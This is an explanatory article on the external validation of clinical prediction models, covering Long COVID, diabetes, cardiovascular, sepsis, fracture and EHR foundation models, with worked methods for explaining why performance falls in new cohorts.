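Of the 1,501 people, 376 were highly symptomatic at some point, but only 57 of them (15%) had U09.9, the diagnosis code for Long COVID. Another 32 people had the code without being highly symptomatic, so 57 of the 89 people with the code (64%) met the survey definition.

The code missed most of the people with severe symptoms. The 36% of coded patients who scored below 11 points weren't necessarily misdiagnosed, because someone with one disabling symptom may not reach that score. Castro and colleagues also tried a broader definition that included B94.8, a code doctors had used before U09.9 existed. It found 34% of the highly symptomatic participants. Of the people with either code, 67% were highly symptomatic and 91% had at least one of the 11 symptoms. The 91% is less impressive given that the published results imply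 about 60% of all participants had at least one.

Of the 1,412 participants without the U09.9 diagnosis code, 319 (23%) were highly symptomatic. A model that flagged exactly the 376 highly symptomatic participants would have a C-statistic of 1 against the survey definition but only 0.71 against the code, because it would flag 319 people without the code and miss 32 who had it. A low C-statistic against the code may therefore mean that the model is poor, that the code is poor, or both. The same uncertainty affects the N3C Long COVID model's result of 0.72 in All of Us, where few participants had the code.

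Castro and colleagues then trained a new model to identify highly symptomatic participants from their records. They counted the days on which each of 941 groups of diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results appeared, and used the LASSO to choose among the groups. On held-out participants, the C-statistic was 0.80 (confidence interval 0.74 to 0.85). At a strict cut-off, the model identified 47% of the highly symptomatic people, and 65% of those it flagged were highly symptomatic. The code alone had identified 15%, with almost the same share of correct flags.

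The 0.80 comes from a new model and doesn't measure how well the N3C model works, because nobody applied the N3C model to these participants. A direct test looks feasible, since RECOVER converts participants' records to OMOP, as N3C does. It would show whether a model trained on clinic visits and codes can find people who report severe symptoms.

The new model also has limits as a predictor of illness. It uses a person's entire record, including care from years before the infection and after Long COVID began. One of its five most important predictors is the U09.9 code itself. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that the model may partly identify people who were already in poor health. They recommend it for finding groups of patients to study, not for diagnosing individuals, and have published software so others can test it elsewhere.

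### Adding survey answers to a record-based model

A replicator with both kinds of data can combine them. The researchers behind *Genetic and Survey Data Improves Performance of Machine Learning Model* kept the N3C model as it was and trained two more on All of Us participants. One used 25 genetic variants, and the other used 32 survey questions together with data from fitness trackers. The final prediction is a weighted average:

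combined probability = 0.58 × N3C model + 0.05 × genetic model + 0.37 × survey and tracker model

In the test group, the N3C model alone had a C-statistic of 0.721. Adding the survey and tracker model raised it to 0.842, and adding genetics as well raised it to 0.855, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. The useful survey answers included participants' ratings of their pain and general health, which doctors rarely record in a form that a model can use.

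The improvement is promising but uncertain. The test group had 944 people, fewer than 20 of them with the Long COVID code. Even assuming 19 cases, the maximum, a standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.59 to 0.85 for the N3C model alone and 0.73 to 0.95 with the survey and tracker data. Because there were so few coded cases for training, the researchers also counted as a case anyone to whom the N3C model gave a probability above 90%, so the new models partly learned to reproduce that model's predictions, including its mistakes.

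The full combination also could not be used for most of the 17,755 people in the study, because only the 944 in the test group (about 5%) had all the kinds of data it needs. At a cut-off that found about 70% of the people with a Long COVID code, only 15% of those flagged by the full combination had the code, compared with 4% for the N3C model. Some of the other 85% may have had Long COVID without a code.

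### A laboratory diagnosis replaced by self-report

In the Long COVID studies, the survey captured the outcome more completely than the records did. A survey can also capture it less completely, when a model built on laboratory tests moves to a survey that only asks questions. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Pall, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) trained a gradient boosting model on 15,685 NHANES participants. The model estimates the probability that a person has diabetes from eight facts that need no blood test, including age, BMI and physical activity. The paper then applied it to 1,285,783 people in the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a US telephone survey, and the C-statistic fell from 0.794 to 0.717.

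In NHANES, people counted as having diabetes if a blood test showed it, if they took medication for it, or if a doctor had told them they had it. In BRFSS, they counted only if a doctor had told them. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes could therefore be a case in NHANES but not in BRFSS. Such people tend to be older and heavier, so the model gives them high risks, and in BRFSS these correct predictions count as mistakes.

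This difference could explain much of the gap in diabetes prevalence, which was 18.5% in NHANES and 13.3% in BRFSS. Casacchia and colleagues cite an estimate that 23% of US adults with diabetes are undiagnosed. Removing 23% of the NHANES cases would lower its prevalence to 14.2%, close to the BRFSS figure. The match may be partly coincidence, because both percentages are unweighted and the BRFSS participants were six years older on average.

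The predictors changed too. Pall and colleagues classified 25.4% of NHANES participants and 75.8% of BRFSS participants as physically active, supposedly by the same standard of 150 minutes of exercise a week. Two samples of US adults are unlikely to differ that much in how active they are, and Pall and colleagues also think the surveys measured activity differently. Physical activity was the model's third most important predictor, and race, the fourth, was missing for 44% of BRFSS participants.

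Some of the published results don't agree with one another. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have diabetes, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who don't. Both follow from the model's sensitivity, its specificity and the share of people with the disease (the prevalence):

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

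NPV = specificity × (1 − prevalence) / [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

The table compares the published values with the results of these formulas.

| | NHANES | BRFSS |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | 76.2% | 68.7% |
| Specificity | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| PPV, published | 43.8% | 22.3% |
| PPV, recomputed | 36.2% | 24.3% |
| NPV, published | 90.1% | 94.1% |
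| NPV, recomputed | 92.8% | 93.3% |

The published predictive values would be right if about 24% of NHANES participants and 12% of BRFSS participants had diabetes, so Pall and colleagues may have calculated them on different groups of people. The error exaggerates the drop in PPV from NHANES to BRFSS, which is 21.5 percentage points in the published figures and 12 when recomputed. Most of the 12-point drop comes from the lower prevalence of diabetes in BRFSS. If the sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their NHANES values, the PPV in BRFSS would still have dropped to 27.7%.

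The comparison of men and women has a similar problem. Pall and colleagues report no significant difference between the C-statistics for the two groups, yet the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

The predicted risks were also inaccurate. The model's Brier score in BRFSS was 0.123, worse than the 0.115 it would have scored by giving everyone a risk of 13.3%. Among people with predicted risks above 50%, only 40% to 45% reported diabetes. Pall and colleagues attribute this to differences between the populations, but their training method is another possible cause. They gave people with diabetes extra weight so that people with and without diabetes counted equally, which makes a model behave as if half the population had the disease. Unless researchers correct for this afterwards, the predicted risks will be too high even in the original population.

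The study can't show how much of the fall in the C-statistic came from the change in outcome, but the NHANES data could have. NHANES participants also report whether a doctor has told them they have diabetes, so Pall and colleagues could have tested the model on the same participants twice, once with the full definition and once with self-report alone. Because the people and predictors would be the same in both tests, the difference in the C-statistic would measure the effect of the definition.

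A similar comparison works for predictors. *Diabetes Life Expectancy Prediction Model Inputs and Results From Patient Surveys* describes a study in which patients with diabetes answered questions about their health, while a research assistant looked for the same information in their records. The researchers could then calculate each patient's score on a mortality index from both sources. Before testing a model in a new population, a replicator who can do this for even a few hundred people will learn how much the predictions depend on the data source.

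## How far performance usually falls in new cohorts

Suppose a replicator tests a model with a published C-statistic of 0.80 and gets 0.74. Whether that is poor depends partly on how other models have done in new patients. The most extensive evidence comes from cardiovascular medicine, where researchers at Tufts Medical Center have reviewed published tests and run many of their own.

### Published tests of cardiovascular models

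Wessler and colleagues analysed 1,846 external validations of 556 models. The median C-statistic was 0.77 in the original patients and 0.73 in the new ones. Because a C-statistic of 0.5 is chance, they measured each change as a share of the model's original lead over chance:

change = (new C − original C) / (original C − 0.5)

Measured as the distance above 0.5, a fall from 0.80 to 0.77 is a loss of 10%. The median change was a loss of 11%, and the middle half of the results ranged from a loss of 32% to a gain of 3%.

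Performance fell in 795 (69%) of the 1,147 tests for which both the original and new C-statistics were available. The paper reports 81%, but that can't be right, because performance rose by at least 2.7% in a quarter of the tests. The 81% figure seems to include tests with no original C-statistic.

Clinicians on the team also graded how closely the new patients resembled the original ones in setting, entry rules, treatments, period and length of follow-up. The median loss was 3.7% in closely related cohorts, 9.0% in related ones and 17.2% in distantly related ones.

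A single model's results can vary much more than these medians suggest. The table shows five of the ten most frequently tested models.

| Model | What it predicts | Tests | Original C-statistic | Median in new cohorts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic EuroSCORE | Death after heart surgery | 94 | Not reported | 0.75 | 0.48–0.90 |
| GRACE | Death after a heart attack or unstable angina | 53 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.60–0.95 |
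| CHA2DS2-VASc | Stroke in atrial fibrillation | 45 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.45–0.93 |
| CHADS2 | Stroke in atrial fibrillation | 37 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.51–0.87 |
| ICH score | Death after a brain haemorrhage | 27 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.69–0.94 |

Wessler and colleagues conclude that a single validation is a poor guide to how a model will perform elsewhere, but part of the variation between validations is chance. The median validation had 861 patients, 68 of them with the outcome. At that size, a standard approximation gives a C-statistic of 0.73 a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.80, so the C-statistics from two such validations could differ by 0.1 even if the model worked equally well in both places.

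The quality of the original study also seems to matter. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, the full report on the Tufts project, rated 529 of the 556 models at high risk of bias because of weaknesses in how researchers built them. Their median loss was 12%, compared with 0.9% for the 20 models rated at low risk. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from so few models.

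### New tests in clinical trial data

A literature review can only include tests that somebody chose to run and publish. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues avoided this problem in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) by testing models themselves. They started with 674 models from the Tufts registry for people with acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina), with heart failure, or at risk of cardiovascular disease. They then looked for suitable patients in 17 publicly available clinical trials.

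Only 104 of the models (15%) could be tested. Most of the others needed predictors that the trials had not recorded. Some models could be tested in more than one trial, which made 158 tests. The researchers applied the published weights unchanged and used each model's own definition of the outcome.

The median C-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the median loss was 49%. This drop is much larger than in the published literature, but trials have strict entry criteria, so their patients are unusually alike and harder to rank by risk. Gulati and colleagues therefore calculated the C-statistic that each model would have had in the trial patients if all its predicted risks had been correct, and the median was 0.68. They attribute about half of the loss to the narrower case mix and the rest to faults in the models. For acute coronary syndrome, case mix explained almost all of the loss. The median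 fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and it would have been only 0.71 if the predicted risks had been correct.

The median loss was also greater in less similar cohorts, rising from 30% in the 57 tests on related cohorts to 55% in the 101 tests on distantly related ones. The clinicians who graded similarity didn't know the models' original C-statistics. They often based their grades on details such as the years of enrolment or how many patients had other illnesses.

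The table converts the losses from both Tufts studies into C-statistics for a model that originally scored 0.80. The last column gives the range for the middle half of the tests.

| Source of the tests | Similarity of the cohorts | Typical new C-statistic | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published literature | Closely related | 0.79 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Published literature | Related | 0.77 | 0.72–0.81 |
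| Published literature | Distantly related | 0.75 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Clinical trials | Related | 0.71 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Clinical trials | Distantly related | 0.64 | 0.60–0.68 |

A result of 0.74 would therefore be unremarkable in a distantly related cohort and rather low in a closely related one. For replications that use health records, the figures from the literature are probably the better guide to how well a model will rank patients, because hospital patients vary more than trial participants. But those figures may be too favourable, because researchers don't publish every test.

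The models were also poorly calibrated in the trials. The median calibration slope was 0.64 (0.77 in related cohorts and 0.59 in distantly related ones), which means the predicted risks were much too extreme. The average error was typically about half the outcome rate, so if 10% of patients had the outcome, predictions were off by about 5 percentage points. This error was no smaller in related cohorts.

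### How often a model would do harm

Gulati and colleagues then asked whether doctors would make better decisions with each model than without it. They called a model harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of treating everyone or treating nobody, whichever was higher. They could check this in 132 of the tests, using thresholds between half and twice the outcome rate. They repeated the analysis after updating the models with data from the trial patients. The table gives the share of tests in which the model was harmful.

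| Version of the model | Threshold at half the outcome rate | At the outcome rate | At twice the outcome rate | Anywhere in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 55% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| Intercept updated | 49% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
| Intercept and slope updated | 19% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| All weights re-estimated | 17% | 0% | 22% | 48% |

The threshold matters so much because treating everyone or treating nobody is sometimes hard to beat. Suppose 10% of patients have the outcome. At a threshold of 10%, both policies have a net benefit of zero, so a model that ranks patients only moderately well can improve on them. At a threshold of 5%, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. The model can improve on this only by finding patients whose risk really is below 5%, and each case it misses cancels out the benefit of sparing 19 people unnecessary treatment.

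The figure of 91% comes from a strict definition, which counts a model as harmful if it falls even slightly short at any threshold in the range, including thresholds that no doctor would use. Nearly half of the models still met this definition after the researchers had re-estimated every weight on the trial patients. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too pessimistic. The results at single thresholds are more informative, and they suggest that an untested model is riskiest when doctors want to identify patients at unusually low or high risk.

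Updating the intercept and slope, which requires estimating only two numbers, achieved most of the possible improvement. However, the paper describes no separate group of patients for testing the updated models. If the same patients were used to update and test the models, the benefit of updating would be somewhat smaller in practice.

### Schizophrenia treatment in five trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models transfer between very similar studies. It used five international antipsychotic drug trials funded by the same company. Two enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, and the others enrolled adults in a first episode, older adults and teenagers. Across the trials, 1,513 patients had a symptom score at the start and after four weeks.

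The researchers trained a penalised regression model on each trial to predict which patients would be in remission at four weeks. Each model could use 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and the assigned treatment. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and equals 0.5 at chance.

| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results better than chance |
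|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within the trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Model from one trial applied to another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Model from four trials applied to the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The pattern was the same with random forests and with other definitions of improvement. Chekroud and colleagues conclude that a model's excellent performance in one setting poorly predicts its performance in future patients.

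In the table, two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 appeared in cross-validation, before the models were tested on patients from another trial. That part is overfitting, which careful internal testing reveals. In the new trial, performance fell only a further 0.06, from 0.60 to 0.54. The 0.60 may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same cross-validation to choose the model's settings from 400 combinations. The models were weak even in cross-validation, and they lost most of their small predictive ability in the new trial.

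Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer:

- The patients may differ too much, since "schizophrenia" covers people at different stages of illness. But models transferred poorly even between the most similar trials.
- The trials may have lacked the right data, such as information about patients' social circumstances, or enough patients.
- Outcomes may depend on the context, such as how a trial recruits and treats people. A model trained on one trial can't learn the effect of something that is the same for everyone in it. However, these trials had similar procedures, and ordinary clinics would differ more.

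The pooled models' results are weak evidence against the third explanation, because the models learned from four contexts and still did no better. But four contexts are very few, and the experiment can't distinguish between the three explanations.

The small samples are a serious limitation. The trial of older adults had 99 patients, 24 of whom reached remission, which is far too few to estimate the effects of 217 predictors. In PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), Chekroud compares small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, the earliest tests in people, which many promising drugs never get past.

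The outcome is also noisy. A patient's symptom rating can vary with the interviewer or a bad week, and a patient just short of remission counts the same as one who hasn't improved at all. No model can predict such variation, so the best achievable score may not be far above 0.60. Trials select patients with similar severity, which makes them harder to tell apart. Balanced accuracy also depends on a cut-off, and remission rates ranged from 24% in older adults to 47% in first-episode patients. A model could therefore rank patients usefully in a new trial and still score near 0.5 because its predicted risks were all too high or too low.

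The study is therefore good evidence against trusting a model trained on one small trial, but weaker evidence about models trained on thousands of patients to predict a clear event such as death. Even in psychiatry, some models transfer well. The antidepressant models of Nunez and colleagues predicted remission about as well in a Canadian trial as in the American one.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat if doctors recognise it early. In 2018, Epic released a model that calculates a risk score for each hospital patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was proprietary, so outsiders could test its scores but not examine how Epic had built it.

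*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The C-statistic was 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported.

Part of this gap comes from how the outcome was defined. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise, though he said its analysis wasn't wrong. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a high score may come too late to help them.

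Later tests of Epic's sepsis model gave very different results from one hospital to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) cites C-statistics from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's models, in which the sepsis model had an average C-statistic of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

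Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The C-statistics were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same health systems. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the independent results were about as good as the developer's.

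But all four health systems had retrained the model on their own patients before using it. The study therefore shows that local versions worked on later patients at the same hospitals, not that a single version would work everywhere. The scores also weren't comparable across sites. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. At the thresholds that detected 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

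Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local retraining on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Its C-statistic was 0.86, similar to that of the retrained versions, so Epic's redesign probably explains much of the improvement. However, they argue that their method of evaluating the model, which is the usual one, is too generous. They used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

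Because a doctor sees each score without knowing what will happen next, the researchers also checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the following eight hours. The average C-statistic was only 0.62. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got 0.75 to 0.86 for a four-hour window, but with retrained models and a different analysis method. Replicators need to know which method produced a published C-statistic, because the choice of method changed it by 0.24 in the same Boston patients.

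### Fracture models in New York and Indiana

An established model can help show whether a new cohort is simply harder to predict. In *Fracture Risk Prediction in Adults Over 50 Years Old*, Qian, Dai and colleagues (2026) built models on 11,510 New York patients who had had a bone density scan, then applied them unchanged to 1,932 patients in Indiana. They also tested FRAX, the most common fracture risk calculator, on the same patients.

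| | New York | Indiana | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Cox regression model | 0.779 | 0.714 | 0.065 |
| FRAX | 0.653 | 0.590 | 0.063 |
| Lead of the new model | 0.126 | 0.124 | |

Overfitting to New York patients could explain why the new model did worse in Indiana, but not why FRAX did, because Qian and colleagues didn't use those patients to build FRAX. Since both models' performance fell by about the same amount, the most likely explanation is that fractures were harder to predict in Indiana, perhaps because of the case mix or the way hospitals recorded fractures. Without FRAX for comparison, the new model's fall of 0.065 would have looked like a weakness of that model. The comparison is approximate because Indiana had only 180 patients with fractures and FRAX predicts a slightly different set of fractures over ten years.

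The models' ranking is less reliable than their advantage over FRAX. Qian and colleagues highlight the Cox model's result in New York, but gradient boosting scored highest in Indiana, at 0.725. The two models' confidence intervals in Indiana (0.662 to 0.765 and 0.675 to 0.776) overlap almost completely, so there is no good reason from these data to prefer either. The researchers did not assess calibration, so the models' predicted risks could be inaccurate in both places.

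### Large models trained on health records

Some newer models learn from the complete records of millions of patients, much as a language model learns from text. They learn to predict the next event in a record, such as a diagnosis or prescription, and researchers can then adapt them to particular tasks. Training on so much data should reduce overfitting, but the models may still learn how one health system records illness.

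In *SurvivEHR*, Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 7.6 billion events from 23 million patients in the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a database of UK general practice records. They tested it on whole practices kept out of the training data. Given a patient's history, the model ranked 263 possible next events, and the true one was among the top two on average. Many next events are routine, which makes this result less impressive. Ranking events by frequency alone put the true one in the top 36. When predicting more than four events ahead, the model did no better than this frequency ranking.

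Researchers can also use the database to train a model in one region and test it in another. Gadd and colleagues compare the North East of England with London, which have different ethnic mixes and levels of deprivation. This can show whether a model performs well on different patients, but it is an undemanding test because the practices all use the same record software and belong to the same national health service, and the same programs prepare all the data. A model could depend heavily on the habits of English GPs and still pass. Gadd and colleagues warn that models built on primary care data may learn patterns "very specific to a given healthcare system".

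Other large models have similar limits. Gadd and colleagues list Curiosity, which was built on 300 million patient records from 310 health systems that all use Epic's software. Testing it on a health system left out of training would involve new hospitals and patients, but the same kind of record. Delphi-2M was trained on data from about 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. A stricter test would apply a finished model, without retraining, to records from another country, or at least to records kept in another company's software.

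### Publication bias and misleading averages

Published studies may understate how far performance falls, because researchers have reasons to report good results. In the Tufts review, the change in discrimination was 9.8 percentage points more favourable when a model was tested in the paper that introduced it than when unconnected researchers tested it. After adjustment for the similarity of the cohorts and other factors, the difference was 5.5 points (confidence interval −0.8 to 11.9), which is suggestive but could be due to chance. Developers may also get better results for legitimate reasons, such as knowing how to prepare the data.

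Bias can also make the falls look too large. Researchers often test an old model to show that their new one is better, so they benefit if the old one does poorly. The failure of a famous model is also easier to publish than that of an obscure one. If a developer chose the most flattering of several analyses, the published C-statistic was too high, and some of the later fall only corrects it. Researchers might also prefer to test models with unusually high scores, which would tend to fall anyway, but there is little sign of this in the Tufts registry, where the median original C-statistic was 0.78 for models that were later tested and 0.77 for the rest.

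Even without any bias, an average over many tests may come from models that have little in common with the one being replicated. Wessler and colleagues found 2,030 tests. The ten most popular models account for 519 of them, about a quarter, and half of those ten models are for heart surgery or heart valve disease.

Averages are even harder to interpret when they compare different models. In *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data*, Shahzad, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 48 studies of models that predict whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. The average C-statistic was 0.81 for models tested only internally and 0.76 for models tested on a later period or at another centre. The difference of 0.05 is not a reliable estimate of the usual fall, because most of the models in the two groups differ and the difference wasn't statistically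 significant. The 95% prediction interval for a new result in a later period or at another centre was 0.55 to 0.89, a range from almost useless to excellent.

Some of that variation comes from when the models make their predictions. In one of the IVF studies, the C-statistic was 0.68 before treatment and 0.73 just before doctors transferred an embryo. Models whose papers didn't specify the moment of prediction averaged 0.91, possibly because some used information that doctors would not yet have. Shahzad and colleagues rated 47 of the 48 studies at high or unclear risk of bias.

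In *Development of tools for all-cause mortality prediction in heart failure patients*, Aerts, Rosengren and colleagues (2026) took the best model from each of 56 studies and used validation-set results where they could. Only 13 of the studies had tested a model on an external cohort, so averages across the 56 mostly describe internal performance. They also note that the Seattle Heart Failure Model, a widely used older model, has performed better in some cohorts than in its original paper, and worse in others.

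Earlier tests of the same model in similar patients are therefore a better guide than any general average. The median result for CHADS2 in 37 earlier tests was 0.65, so a replicator who gets 0.65 has a typical result, even though the original figure was 0.82.

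## Finding out why performance changed, and what updating can repair

Even a typical fall in performance needs an explanation, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the new patients are harder to rank, new weights won't help much. If the replicating team entered a blood test in the wrong units, it should correct the units and leave the model unchanged.

### Possible causes

The table lists the main possible causes of a change in performance, with examples for the invented heart failure model. That model uses age and any emergency admission in the previous year to predict a return to hospital.

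| Cause | Example | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting in the original study | The weight of 0.9 for an emergency admission was partly chance | See whether the developers corrected their published results for overfitting |
| Different case mix | The new hospital treats only people over 80, so ages vary less | Calculate the C-statistic expected from the new patients' predicted risks |
| Different measurement | The new records miss admissions to other hospitals | Compare the records with a second source for a sample of patients |
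| Different clinical practice | Nurses visit everyone with a recent emergency admission and prevent some returns | Test the model on patients from before the visits began |
| A real difference in how predictors relate to the outcome | Most of the new patients have a type of heart failure in which age matters less | Refit the model and compare the weights, after checking the other causes |
| An error by the replicator | The team counts admissions over two years instead of one | Run made-up patients whose correct predictions are known |

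*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) divides the causes of failure at new sites into two groups. Experimental causes, such as overfitting and mismatched definitions, are under the researchers' control. Inherent causes come from how people fall ill and how hospitals treat them and record their care. Lasko and colleagues argue that inherent causes probably explain many failures, but they know of no experiment that measures how common each group is.

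Different causes can also produce the same numbers. The nurses' visits and the mistake in counting admissions would both make emergency admissions look like a weaker predictor. A team should look for its own errors first, because they are usually the easiest cause to check and can produce the same results as most of the others.

### How case mix changes the C-statistic

The C-statistic depends on both the model and how much patients' risks differ. If every patient's true risk is between 9% and 11%, chance mostly determines who has the outcome, and even a model that predicts every risk correctly will have a low C-statistic.

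A simple formula shows the size of the effect. It applies when the outcome is rare, the model is correct, and the linear predictor has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s:

C ≈ Φ(s/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The formula follows in three steps:

1. Nearly everyone in the cohort is free of a rare outcome, so the linear predictors of patients without it have about the same average as the whole cohort and a standard deviation of s.
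2. At low risks, a patient's risk is roughly proportional to e^(linear predictor). Patients with the outcome therefore come disproportionately from the upper end of the distribution. Their average is higher by s², but their standard deviation is still s.
3. The difference between a random patient with the outcome and a random patient without it has an average of s² and a standard deviation of s√2. The probability that this difference is positive is Φ(s²/(s√2)), which simplifies to Φ(s/√2).

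The C-statistic is 0.76 when s = 1.0 and 0.69 when s = 0.7, although the model is perfectly correct in both cohorts. The formula slightly overestimates the C-statistic for common outcomes. If half the patients have the outcome, the actual value for s = 1.0 is about 0.74.

Linear predictors are often not normally distributed, so it is better to work from the predicted risks themselves. *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings* (van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues, 2016) introduces a way to do this, the model-based concordance, which is the C-statistic expected in the new patients if the model is correct. Calculating it doesn't require their outcomes.

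Take two patients, one with a higher predicted risk p and one with a lower risk q. The probability that only the higher-risk patient has the outcome is p(1 − q), and the probability that only the lower-risk patient has it is q(1 − p). For a logistic model:

expected C = sum of p(1 − q) over all pairs / sum of [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] over all pairs

For three patients with risks of 10%, 20% and 50%, the expected C-statistic is 1.03/1.26 = 0.82. For three patients with risks of 20%, 25% and 30%, it is only 0.665/1.13 = 0.59. Gulati and colleagues' benchmark of 0.68 for cardiovascular models in trial patients is an expected C-statistic of this kind.

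The calculation assumes that the predicted risks are correct, so an overfitted model's extreme predictions make the expected C-statistic too high. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes a version that first corrects the linear predictor with a calibration intercept and slope estimated in the new patients. If the slope is below 1, the corrected risks are closer together and the expected C-statistic falls.

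### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team tests a published logistic model on 2,000 new patients, of whom 200 have the outcome.

| Figure | C-statistic | How the team gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 0.76 | From the original paper |
| Expected | 0.69 | From the new patients' predicted risks, without their outcomes |
| Observed | 0.65 | By applying the published weights and comparing the predictions with the outcomes |
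| Refitted | 0.68 | By estimating new weights and testing them with cross-validation |

The drop from 0.76 to 0.69 suggests that the new patients are more alike than the original ones, but the team may have caused the drop by filling in a missing predictor with the average value. Doing so brings the predicted risks closer together, which lowers the expected figure even if the new patients are as varied as the original ones.

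The observed figure is 0.04 below the expected one, so the model seems to rank these patients less well than a correct model would. This could result from overfitting, poor measurement, different practice, a real difference in the predictors' effects or a coding mistake. It could also be chance, because a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.69 for the observed figure, which just reaches the expected one.

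Refitting recovers 0.03 of the missing 0.04, so the predictors still carry almost as much information as expected, and most of the shortfall seems to come from the published weights. The new weights may help explain why the published ones fit badly. If one has changed sign, the team should suspect a coding error or a local practice. If many have moved a little in no obvious pattern, overfitting in the original study is more likely, although a small new cohort could also cause this.

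The remaining difference of 0.01, between 0.68 and 0.69, is too small to interpret. If refitting had given 0.65 again, the team would have to consider whether the new hospital measures the predictors or the outcome less accurately, or whether 200 outcomes are too few to estimate better weights.

A significance test cannot replace these comparisons. Nieboer, Van Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing discriminative performance at external validation of clinical prediction models*, warn that a permutation test proposed for this purpose may mislead when the two cohorts differ in case mix.

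### Measuring how much two cohorts differ

An expected C-statistic shows the effect of case mix on ranking, but not how different the two groups of patients are. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, propose a "membership model" that tries to tell the cohorts apart. A team can build one in four steps:

1. Put the patients from both cohorts into one table.
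2. Label each original patient 1 and each new patient 0.
3. Fit a logistic model that predicts this label from the original model's predictors and its outcome.
4. Calculate the membership model's C-statistic.

A result near 0.5 means the two groups look alike, and a result near 1 means they are easy to tell apart. Debray and colleagues also compare the average and standard deviation of the linear predictor between the two cohorts.

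Researchers tried this with a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, using seven patient characteristics and the D-dimer blood test. They built the model on one cohort and tested it on three others.

| | Original | Cohort 1 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
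| Had a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| C-statistic of membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| C-statistic of clot model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration intercept, slope fixed at 1 | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

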